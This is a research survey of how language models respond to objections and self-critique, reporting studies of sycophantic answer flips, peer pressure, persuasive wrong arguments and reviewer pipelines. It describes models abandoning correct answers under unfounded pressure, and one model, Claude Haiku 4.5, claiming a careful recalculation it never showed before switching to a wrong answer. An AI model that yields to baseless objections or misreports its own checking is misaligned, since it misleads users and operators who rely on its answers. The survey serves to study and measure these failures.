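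Models that can see their first answer usually keep it more often than this, but many still change it for no good reason. Qu and colleagues showed four small open models comments from six simulated peers, who in one condition said only that they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers in that condition, from 7.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 44.3% for Mistral 7B. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers always took each model's most likely reply. Six unsure peers are not quite a neutral control, since their doubt may suggest that the question is hard, and deleting the objection avoids this problem.

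A control that removes the objection has to keep everything else, including the formatting instructions, or the comparison will mix their effects with the objection's. Gupta and colleagues used objections that ended with a request for a concise answer, and in one test they moved that request, word for word, into the original question. The share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected barely changed. The move had no effect on Qwen3 4B.

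An operator can also use the control to find which part of the reviewer's job improves the results of a working pipeline. In the example with A = 0.5, the reviewer rejected 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and the author ruined 5 and repaired 15. Suppose the operator replays those 40 conversations, replacing each critique with a simple request to answer again, and the author now ruins 1 answer and repairs 12. The control gains 11 points, while the full pipeline gains 10. The reviewer is still useful for choosing which answers to reopen, but its written critiques make the outcome slightly worse.

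### SycoLens

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used a protocol called SycoLens to run about 760,000 replays of eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with matched controls. Each replay contains a question, an earlier answer (normally the model's own), one line from a user and a request to answer again. The control deletes only the user's line. The effect of an objection is the share of answers that change after it, minus the share that change in the control.

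A script like this objects to every answer, so f and r are both 1. It can measure how an author responds to a particular objection (d and g), but f and r must be measured with the reviewer the operator plans to use. The script must also make the same objection to right and wrong answers. Ma and colleagues challenged correct answers with pressure alone and wrong ones with evidence. This suited their purpose, but their two rates measure responses to different messages, so they can't be used together in the formula.

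Most of the replays used 240 short first-person accounts of an action, and the model had to judge whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable. For these accounts, Huang and Zhang measured only changes in the verdict and did not treat any verdict as correct. Some of the user's lines stated the opposite opinion, such as "I'm certain this was wrong." Others disputed the answer without offering another, such as "Are you sure?" The table gives the effects, in percentage points, of a fairly confident opposing opinion and of the line "I don't think your answer is right."

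| Model | Opposing opinion | Bare dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how far each line moved them and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The agreement was 0.82 between rankings from opinions of different strength, 0.88 between rankings from different civil disputes, and −0.01 between rankings from opinions and rankings from disputes. The eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, was added too late to be ranked. It changed its usual first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays, and Claude Opus 5 also barely moved on these questions.

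A model that keeps its answer when a reviewer writes "this is wrong" may still change it when the reviewer writes "the answer should be B". The opinions and disputes in SycoLens differ in tone as well as in whether they name an answer, but Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of naming an answer separately. In small open models, adding a named answer to an otherwise identical objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, had found that models yield much more to objections that arrive before they answer than to later ones, but all of its early objections named an answer and some of the later ones did not. When Gupta and colleagues compared early and later objections that all named an answer, the difference reversed in three of five comparisons.

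Huang and Zhang also sampled each model 21 times on each moral question before applying any pressure. The effect of an opposing opinion was 39.7 points larger on questions where at least four samples disagreed with the rest than on questions where all 21 agreed. The gap was 36.5 points for the bare dispute. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten questions where it was closest to undecided, compared with 25.5 over the whole set. But questions where all 21 samples agreed were far more common, and they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

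An average flip rate therefore depends on how many questions in the test the model is undecided on. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, for example, Mistral Small 3.2 switched its answer on 19.8% of all economics questions, but on 13.5% of those it had answered the same way in all 100 samples.

### Recomputing and giving way

To test whether changing an answer made it more accurate, Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic questions. In each question, a small program updates two counters by fixed rules for a number of rounds, and the model must say whether one counter ends above or below a threshold.

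Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to objections by checking its answer. It abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51.1 points after an opposing opinion and 65.2 points after a bare dispute. Without an objection, 15% of its replies showed numerical working. After four of the six civil objections, 70% to 91% did, and at least 84% of those replies ended on the correct side. When the user claimed to be certain, it checked less often and switched without visible working much more often, but it still abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones.

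Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer 98% of the time when it showed no working after an opposing opinion, and it gave up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one replay, the counter ends at 87 after 54 rounds, below the threshold of 93.5, and Haiku had correctly answered "smaller". After the user gave an opposing opinion, Haiku announced a careful recalculation but showed none, then gave a value of 94 and answered "larger". But after a plain "Are you sure?", Haiku gave up wrong answers 17.5 points more often than correct ones, so its tendency to give up correct answers more often isn't a fixed trait of the model.

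These results cover only the models' visible text. A model could calculate without showing it, although nine of the eleven ran with their separate reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

A written derivation can make a model less likely to change its answer when challenged, whether or not the answer is right. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with prepared text and then objected to it. When the text was a complete and correct round-by-round calculation, the objection raised the rate at which the model abandoned the correct answer by 4 to 6 percentage points. When the text gave just the final value and the answer, the rise was 17 to 32 points. They then put an error into one round of the calculation and carried it through to a wrong answer. The objection's effect on how often the model corrected this answer was 29 to 41 points smaller than when the text gave only the wrong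 value and answer.

Sonnet 4.6 was still more likely to give up a flawed calculation than a sound one. It corrected the flawed calculation in 57% of replies to one dispute and 38% of replies to another, and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. Much of the protection also came from how the text looked. Filler of the same length, which merely asserted that someone had checked the work, gave correct answers about a third of the protection against an opinion and three quarters of it against a dispute. On newly written programs, a flawed derivation again protected wrong answers in Sonnet 4.6, but the results were too uncertain to confirm that right answers were protected. In Haiku, a flawed derivation made correction more likely after an opposing opinion.

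A visible derivation lowers both d and g in the accounting formula. This may help an author with few errors to repair and many correct answers to protect, but hurt a weak author. An operator who adds the author's derivation to the transcript should remeasure both rates.

### Other ways to miscount

The wording of the final question can make a model appear to flip or hide a real flip. Huang and Zhang also asked the moral questions in yes/no form, sometimes as "was the action wrong?" and sometimes as "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these. Under pressure, most of the clear shifts in the balance of answers were towards "no". If a model first judged an action wrong, this drift looks like a flip when the question is whether the action was wrong, but like firmness when the question is whether it was acceptable. The probability of "yes", summed over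 both wordings, fell by as much as 26.4 points, and a test with only one wording includes half of that drift in its result. Averaging the two wordings removes the drift only if the probability of "yes" has room to fall under both. Having the author write out its final answer is safer than asking whether it still stands by the old one.

The number of options also affects whether a flip looks like a correction. With two options, any change from a wrong answer produces the right one, so a reviewer that only gets the author to switch will appear to correct it. With four options, a random switch from a wrong answer is right only a third of the time. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models seldom recovered from a wrong first choice on multiple-choice questions, while in free writing they repaired more wrong answers but also moved away from more correct ones. The test should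 therefore use the same answer format as the pipeline.

Some correct first answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, it will get 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers will be luck. Losing a lucky answer lowers accuracy, so the formula rightly counts it, but it is poor evidence that the model gives up what it knows. Haiku's answer of "smaller" is an example of a lucky answer, since its working arrived at 93 and the true value was 87. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) screens out many guesses by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly again after the options swap positions.

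A low beneficial revision rate is hard to interpret because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The model may be ignoring good objections, or it may be unable to solve the problem even after one. SycoLens reduces this problem on the arithmetic questions by comparing right and wrong answers that the same model gave to the same question in different samples. It then gives equal weight to questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, so that a drift back to the model's usual answer should largely cancel out. An operator who only wants to know whether a pipeline raises accuracy can skip this correction, because the pipeline has to answer the harder questions too.

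A model may also withdraw its answer without giving another. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared emotional objections with plain ones on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When they counted only changes to a wrong answer, the odds ratio was 0.41, so plain objections did more damage. When they also counted withdrawn answers, it was 1.47, which would mean emotional objections did more damage, but that figure is not statistically significant. Between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were replies to the framing of the objection. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. Withdrawals should be counted separately, since "I don't know" usually harms a user less than a confident error.

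Scoring software can also produce false revisions. A program that looks for a final answer usually marks a reply wrong if it can't find one. If the first reply ran out of space and the revision states an answer, the program records a repair, even if the model never changed its answer. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from changes between two readable answers. Different prompts turned an apparent loss from self-review into an apparent gain, while the change among readable answers stayed small. In a smaller test of two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, apparent gains reached 27.5 points, none of which came from changes between readable answers.

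Numerical precision can also change a model's answers. Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model with the same prompts at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and about one label in ten changed. An operator who runs the critique on one system and the control on another could mistake changes like these for an effect of the reviewer.

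## Whether objections mislead more often than they correct

Early work on this question measured only the net effect of an objection. Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure? Challenging LLMs Leads to Performance Drops in the FlipFlop Experiment*, gave ten models seven classification tasks and then challenged their answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average. Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 17%. Because this drop was much smaller than the share of answers changed, many of the changes must have corrected an error or replaced one wrong answer with another.

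Objections can cause a net loss of accuracy even if models don't give in more readily when they are right, because models may start with more right answers than wrong ones. Several experiments from 2026 therefore report how often models abandon right answers separately from how often they correct wrong ones.

### Six peers who agree

Qu and colleagues had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, science and general knowledge. Each model then read short messages from six invented peers, who gave an answer but no reason (such as "I go with (B)"), and answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the correct answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, which served as the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

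Peers who were unanimously wrong raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while peers who were unanimously right raised the beneficial revision rate from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The table gives the rates for each model, in percent.

| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all peers wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all peers right |
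|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

The average describes none of these models well. Qwen adopted almost any answer that all six peers gave. Gemma mostly ignored its peers, and 95% of its wrong answers stayed wrong even when all six gave the right one. Mistral moved 15.5 points toward peers who were right and 9.6 points toward peers who were wrong. Only Llama and Gemma were easier to mislead than to correct on both measures, the final rate and the rise over the baseline.

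Qwen's results also show a problem with the baseline. Qwen followed unanimous right peers slightly more often than unanimous wrong ones, but the increases over the baseline suggest a strong tendency to be misled. Wrong peers raised its harmful revision rate by 91.4 points, while right peers raised its beneficial revision rate by only 42.6. In the mixed condition, which served as the baseline, the correct answer already had three votes and each wrong answer had one, so Qwen corrected more than half of its errors there. Across all four models, the increases over the baseline differ by 28.5 points, but the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, differ by only 11.4.

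Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may lower the beneficial revision rate. But a model is probably less sure of its answers to hard questions, which should make it more likely to change them.

One of their follow-up results covers only answers that were wrong to begin with, which helps separate the effect of a question's difficulty from the effect of whether the peers were right. When the peers agreed on a wrong option, 56.8% of these answers changed to it, compared with 51.5% when the peers agreed on the right option. The first figure understates the influence of the wrong peers, because the researchers picked the wrong option at random, and it matched the model's existing answer one time in three on questions with four options and one time in nine on questions with ten. So the models followed wrong peers more readily than right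 ones even on questions they had first got wrong, and difficulty can't explain the whole asymmetry.

The researchers also gave some peers titles such as "team leader" or "research director". Adding one title in the mixed condition raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the beneficial revision rate. In another test, the titled peers all gave one answer and the untitled peers all gave another. Going from one titled peer to five made the models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. But each added title also moved a vote to the titled side, so this test can't separate the effect of the titles from the effect of the majority.

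Asking the models to reconsider the whole conversation before settling on an answer cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peer was wrong, and beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% when the peer was right. Both rates fell by a little over a third, so the models became no better at telling right peers from wrong ones. Asking them to reason step by step cut harmful revisions to 36.5%, but also made them less likely to accept a correction. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model that has written out its reasoning for a wrong answer may keep following that reasoning.

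### How the balance changes with model size

The peers in that experiment always proposed an answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used objections that only cast doubt on the first answer. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then replied with one of four scripted lines. One expressed plain doubt, one claimed expertise, one expressed distress and one said that everyone else disagreed. None gave evidence or named another answer. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.)

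After objections, Qwen changed 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones. Llama changed 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that objections make right answers wrong at about three times the rate that they correct wrong ones, but they note that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a random new answer to a trivia question will nearly always be wrong. The evidence on corrections is also limited, with 17 successes in 136 conversations for Qwen and 19 in 136 for Llama.

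In their second study, Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models on 568 questions, with five wordings of each kind of objection. Before collecting any data, they registered a prediction that objections would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right at every model size. The table shows the results.

| Model | Beneficial revision rate | Harmful revision rate | Harmful divided by beneficial |
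|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 3.6% | 17.9% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 7.9% | 31.0% | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 13.3% | 23.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 19.4% | 18.3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 22.9% | 15.1% | 0.7 |
| Llama 1B | 9.7% | 34.6% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8% | 44.2% | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B | 33.3% | 31.9% | 1.0 |

Contrary to the prediction, the ratio fell steadily in both families as model size increased, reaching about 1 at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the drop came from more frequent corrections. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, the beneficial revision rate rose more than sixfold, while the harmful rate fell only from 17.9% to 15.1%. Llama 8B gave up right answers nearly as often as Llama 1B did. The objections contained no information about the right answer, so the larger models probably corrected more errors because they knew more and could find the right answer on a second try.

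Aamir and Bin Adil describe an objection to a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters as "roughly neutral". That would be true only if the model got half of its first answers right. Qwen 7B got at least 345 of the 568 questions right. If a user objected to all 568 answers, the rates in the table imply that the model would change about 63 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 43 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall by three to four percentage points, even though it is slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. At Qwen 14B's rates, objecting to every answer would raise a model's accuracy only if it started below about 60%.

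The ratios for individual models are also uncertain. The beneficial rates come from 120 to 224 conversations per model, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap at 7 billion parameters and above. The steady decline across both families is better evidence than Qwen 14B's ratio, which may not be below 1.

Testing with five wordings overturned part of the first study's result. In the first study, Llama 1B gave up 52.4% of its right answers after the distressed objection and 37.8% after plain doubt, while Qwen 1.5B gave up 37.7% and 49.7%. With more wordings, the difference in Llama 1B disappeared, so it had depended on the particular sentences. Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 7B still gave up more right answers after plain doubt, and Llama 8B gave up more after distress. An operator who tests a pipeline with a single scripted objection could easily mistake the effect of one sentence for a property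 of the model.

### Tests that challenge only right answers

A written critique usually gives reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how well models resist reasons for a wrong answer when no one expresses disagreement. They first had a model write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In a new conversation, a model answered the same question. If it was right, it read the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice, and answered again.

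When the seven models read their own arguments without knowing who had written them, they abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen 3.5 35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The researchers turned off the models' separate reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway.

On average, models were about as likely to give up a right answer after reading their own argument against it as after reading another model's. With ten-sentence arguments, the rates were 50.2% and 48.6%. The choice of model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in these results, and the choice of model writing the argument accounted for 12.0%. This suggests that replacing self-review with review by a different model does little to keep a model from being misled by a bad critique, although it may reduce the number of bad critiques.

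Argument quality still mattered. When Nikeghbal and colleagues chose the argument that had swayed the most models on each question, the average rate rose to 61.5%. GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these arguments, the largest share, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.7%. The models that were hardest to sway tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. A strong reviewer may therefore make fewer mistakes than a weak one, but its mistakes may be harder for an author to reject.

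Telling a model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen 3.5 4B. Own-answer bias makes a model keep an answer it can see it gave, but here a similar label on the opposing argument made the model more likely to abandon that answer. When a pipeline has a model review its own work, it may therefore matter whether the prompt identifies the author of the critique as well as that of the answer.

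The rate also varied by subject, from an average across models of 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% on questions about moral disputes. Eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology and mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can check an argument more easily when the question has one provable answer. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that, in logic puzzles, models resisted a false claim far better when a single clue refuted it.

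*Who Flips?* tests only whether a model keeps a right answer, so a model that seldom abandons one may judge arguments well or may rarely change its mind. In the experiment with six peers, Gemma 2 9B abandoned fairly few right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

A prominent test of climate knowledge has the same limitation. UNESCO and University College London presented a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) says that the researchers tested up to 33 leading models. Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly.

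The researchers then had users repeatedly dispute the right answers of 15 models. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian. When a model gave in, it did so at the first objection about 80% of the time. Every model eventually gave in on some questions, but the size of the fall means they must have kept most of their right answers.

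Accuracy can only fall when users dispute only right answers, and InternetUA gives no figure for how often an objection corrected a wrong one. Its account therefore doesn't show whether users misled these models more easily than they could have corrected them. The size of the fall also conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that eight current models adopted a wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about common facts and simple clinical facts, even after three objections. The models, the questions or the users' arguments could explain the difference. The climate result is a reason to test a model on established facts before relying on it, but it doesn't give operators a rate to apply to other models.

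### The verdict and the reasons

A critique often combines a verdict that the answer is wrong with the reasons for that verdict. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested the verdict and the reasons separately on questions about cause and effect. One question is about cars and the growth of suburbs, where a model can easily assert a cause without considering other explanations.

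A reviewer model, GPT-4o, read the scenario and the author model's reasoning but not the correct answer. It wrote either a causal critique, which might point to a third factor that could explain both events, or a general critique of similar length and form without causal terms. Some messages also told the author model that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was.

The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that got 87.5% of the benchmark right at first. The last column applies the accounting formula to these rates, assuming the author receives the message after every answer.

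| Message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers ruined | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | +1.3 |
| Verdict alone | 81.8% | 30.6% | −16.6 |
| Causal critique with verdict | 84.7% | 10.2% | +1.7 |
| Causal critique alone | 55.9% | 0% | +7.0 |
| General critique alone | 34.5% | 0% | +4.3 |

The verdict alone often made the model change its answer, whether or not that answer was right. Without the verdict, the causal critique repaired fewer errors but ruined no right answers. Its content also mattered, since it repaired 21.4 points more of the wrong answers than the general critique did. If a reviewer objects to every answer, as many self-review prompts require, the causal critique without a verdict gives the best result in the table. If a reviewer rarely rejects a right answer, the verdict may be worth including despite the risk to right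 answers, because it raised the share of repaired errors from 55.9% to 84.7%.

Each message was tested on 170 wrong answers but only 49 right ones. The causal critique turned none of the 49 right answers wrong, but with so few trials, its true rate of harmful revisions could still be about 6%. The verdict alone turned 15 of them wrong, clearly more than the causal critique did. "Are you sure?" turned three wrong, and its difference from the causal critique could be chance. In a repeat of the experiment, the causal critique again made none of 49 right answers wrong, while "Are you sure?" made four wrong.

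The benchmark also suits this kind of critique, because its questions are designed so that inferring a cause from a correlation gives the wrong answer. A critic that keeps asking about other causes will therefore tend to correct wrong answers without changing right ones. On questions where the obvious cause is the real one, the same critique might do more harm.

Chang and Geng report a similar pattern for GPT-5.2, with the verdict alone turning about 30% of right answers wrong and neither critique turning any wrong without it. Those figures deserve less weight because GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 3.7% to about 99% between February and April 2026 under the same prompt and scoring. At the later rate, it would have answered only about ten of the 1,360 questions correctly, yet each condition includes roughly 49 right answers. The results for "Are you sure?" are also inconsistent, since it turned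 20% of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong in an earlier test on 20 right answers but none in April.

A critique can mislead even when it leaves out the verdict. In *Who Flips?*, arguments for a particular wrong option made GPT-5.1 give up 23.4% of its right answers, even though they didn't include a statement that the model was wrong. GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote its critiques by examining the author's reasoning without being given the answer. An operator who removes "this is wrong" from a reviewer's template but lets the reviewer argue for its preferred answer may remove little of the risk.

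### What depends on the model, the task and the wording

Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of these experiments, and its harmful revision rate varies widely between them. It gave up 31.9% of its right answers after scripted doubt on trivia questions, 79.6% when six peers agreed on a wrong option, and 97.3% after reading an argument for a wrong option. Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 18.3% after scripted doubt and 95.5% when six peers agreed on a wrong option. Both the questions and the objections differ between experiments, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of either. They do show that a model's harmful revision rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

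The ratio between the two directions varies less for these two models. In the trivia experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers slightly less often than it corrected wrong ones. With unanimous peers, it gave up right answers about 1.3 times as often as it corrected wrong ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B the two rates were nearly equal in both experiments, although it was about five times as likely to change its answer with unanimous peers as in the trivia experiment. Much smaller models did far worse when the objection expressed only doubt, probably because they couldn't find the right answer themselves.

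Objections therefore don't always mislead models more often than they correct them. Among newer models, Huang and Zhang found with SycoLens that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong arithmetic answers more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite after an opposing opinion. But across these studies, most models gave up a substantial share of their right answers after objections that contained no valid evidence against those answers.

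The reviewer's false rejections can matter more to an operator than asymmetry in how the author responds. If a reviewer objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the author responds at Llama 3.1 8B's rates from the trivia experiment, the pipeline helps when the author's starting accuracy is below 76%. The limit is 69% with the model's more lopsided rates from the six-peer experiment. If the reviewer instead objects to 40% of right answers, the limits fall to 61% and 53%.

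## Running self-critique and outside review

A reviewer that rejects many right answers does not always lower accuracy, because the model that wrote the answers may ignore it. But a model that ignores its reviewer also misses the corrections it needs. The balance depends on the operator's decisions about who reviews, whether the model can tell that the draft is its own, what each review must contain and how many rounds of review and revision to run. Each decision can increase own-answer bias or the overweighting of objections, and a setting that reduces one may increase the other.

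### Early gains and early failures

In early tests, self-review improved models' output much more on some tasks than on others. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, then criticise and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with every earlier draft and criticism in view. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45. In school mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points, and ChatGPT wrote that everything looked good in 94% of its reviews. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above five points.

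Some earlier experiments on self-correction used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this helped. In school mathematics, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it. On common-sense questions, one round of unaided self-review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options there often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them.

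Huang and colleagues also found that some of *Self-Refine*'s gains came from a weak first prompt. On the sentence-writing task, the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When they moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them given the Error Location*, Gladys Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled to locate logical mistakes but reliably corrected them once told where they were. This fits the pattern in *Self-Refine*. A model can easily tell that a sentence lacks a required word, but it may have to solve a mathematics problem again to find the faulty step.

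### Whether the model sees the draft as its own

Later work suggests that models also miss errors they could find, because the errors are in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", in two places. In one version, the user had written it. In the other, it stood in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

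1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

In 14 open models that answer without reasoning first, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models were able to correct these errors.

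Models that reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning switched off and from 89.4% with it switched on. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore bring the blind spot back.

Tsui wrote the errors into the replies, so the 64.5% does not estimate how many mistakes models miss in ordinary use. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When a user presented the same text, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of those errors. The comparison also changes more than who wrote the text, because a model finishing its own reply has no new message to respond to, whereas most pipelines ask for a review in a new message.

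Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to a real pipeline by ending every conversation with the same request to check the reasoning. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. In some conversations they then repeated the step verbatim, labeled as a user message, a tool output or an entry from the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best of these labels increased how often models named and rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points.

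Repetition alone didn't explain the effect. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected the wrong step in 16.7% of tasks without a second copy, 23.3% when the copy appeared in its own reasoning, and 70.0% when the copy came from memory. But each combination had only 30 tasks, and Chen and colleagues had kept only tasks where the model had left the error uncorrected before they asked it to check.

The relabelling also produced no clear gain in final accuracy. Without it, Qwen already reached the right final answer in 76.7% of tasks and Llama 3.3 70B in 70.0%, usually by working around the wrong step without mentioning it. With the memory label, Llama rejected the step in 86.7% of tasks, up from none, but its final accuracy fell to 56.7%, which could be due to chance. The label may still be useful to an operator who wants a readable list of errors, but a longer list doesn't mean the final answers are better.

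Authorship labels also affect scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that model judges scored identical items 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the items were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as coming from another source, and that the true source made almost no difference.

A model is likely to review its own draft leniently if the prompt identifies it as the author, so leaving that information out of the review prompt seems sensible. Hiding the draft from the model when it revises is riskier, because this can make it more likely to accept bad objections as well as good ones. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in response to opposing advice about twice as often when it could not see its first answer.

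### Self-review against an outside reviewer

Tanveer tested the effect of changing only the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed these solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Whenever a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once. The table shows the outcomes for the first two reviewers.

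| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 |
| of those, changed to a wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 | 27 |
| of those, repaired | 9 | 12 |
| of those, changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| of those, left unchanged | 9 | 3 |
| Right answers at the end | 58 | 64 |

Self-review caught 85% of the errors (r) but rejected 35% of the right answers (f). The outside reviewer caught 56% and rejected 2%. The other two rates in the accounting formula are d = 0.17 and g = 0.22 for self-review, and d = 0 and g = 0.44 for the outside reviewer. From a starting accuracy of 52%, the formula gives a final accuracy of 58% with self-review and 64% with the outside reviewer.

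Outside review led to more repaired answers than self-review, though it reopened fewer than half as many. This may be partly because the outside reviewer rejected different errors, which were easier for Gemini to repair. Half of Gemini's changes after outside review were repairs, compared with about a quarter after self-review, but there were so few changes that the difference could be chance.

Outside review's gain of 12 points is very unlikely to be chance, since it repaired 12 answers and ruined none. Self-review's gain of six points is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers. The evidence for a difference in false rejections is much stronger, because self-review rejected 17 right answers that the outside reviewer accepted, and the reverse never happened. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that another model's bad arguments sway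 an author about as much as its own, but an outside reviewer can still help by making fewer of them.

Llama 3.1 8B's reviews roughly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used on each problem but changed no answers. Llama rejected only two solutions, and Gemini kept both. In one review, Llama fluently restated a wrong solution and endorsed its answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

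This is a small pilot with one author model, one kind of problem and one round of revision. The outside reviewer differed from Gemini in more than its family. It asked for fewer revisions than self-review did, but the pipeline used almost twice as many extra tokens with it, so longer work on each review may explain some of its success. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have led them to object to steps they couldn't see. A provider's limit also cut off 16% of the outside reviewer's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances, which could have lowered both its false rejections and the number of errors it caught.

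The experiment also has no matched control, so it supports using this reviewer to choose which answers to reopen but can't show how much the reviewer's written criticisms helped.

### How a stubborn author hides a bad reviewer

During self-review, the reviewer objected to 18 right answers. Gemini ignored 15 of those objections but accepted the other three, each time replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In one case the reviewer argued that some of the 17 circles in a solution must coincide, and Gemini changed the correct answer from 17 to 7. An operator who counted only the three lost answers out of 52 might wrongly conclude that the reviewer was safe.

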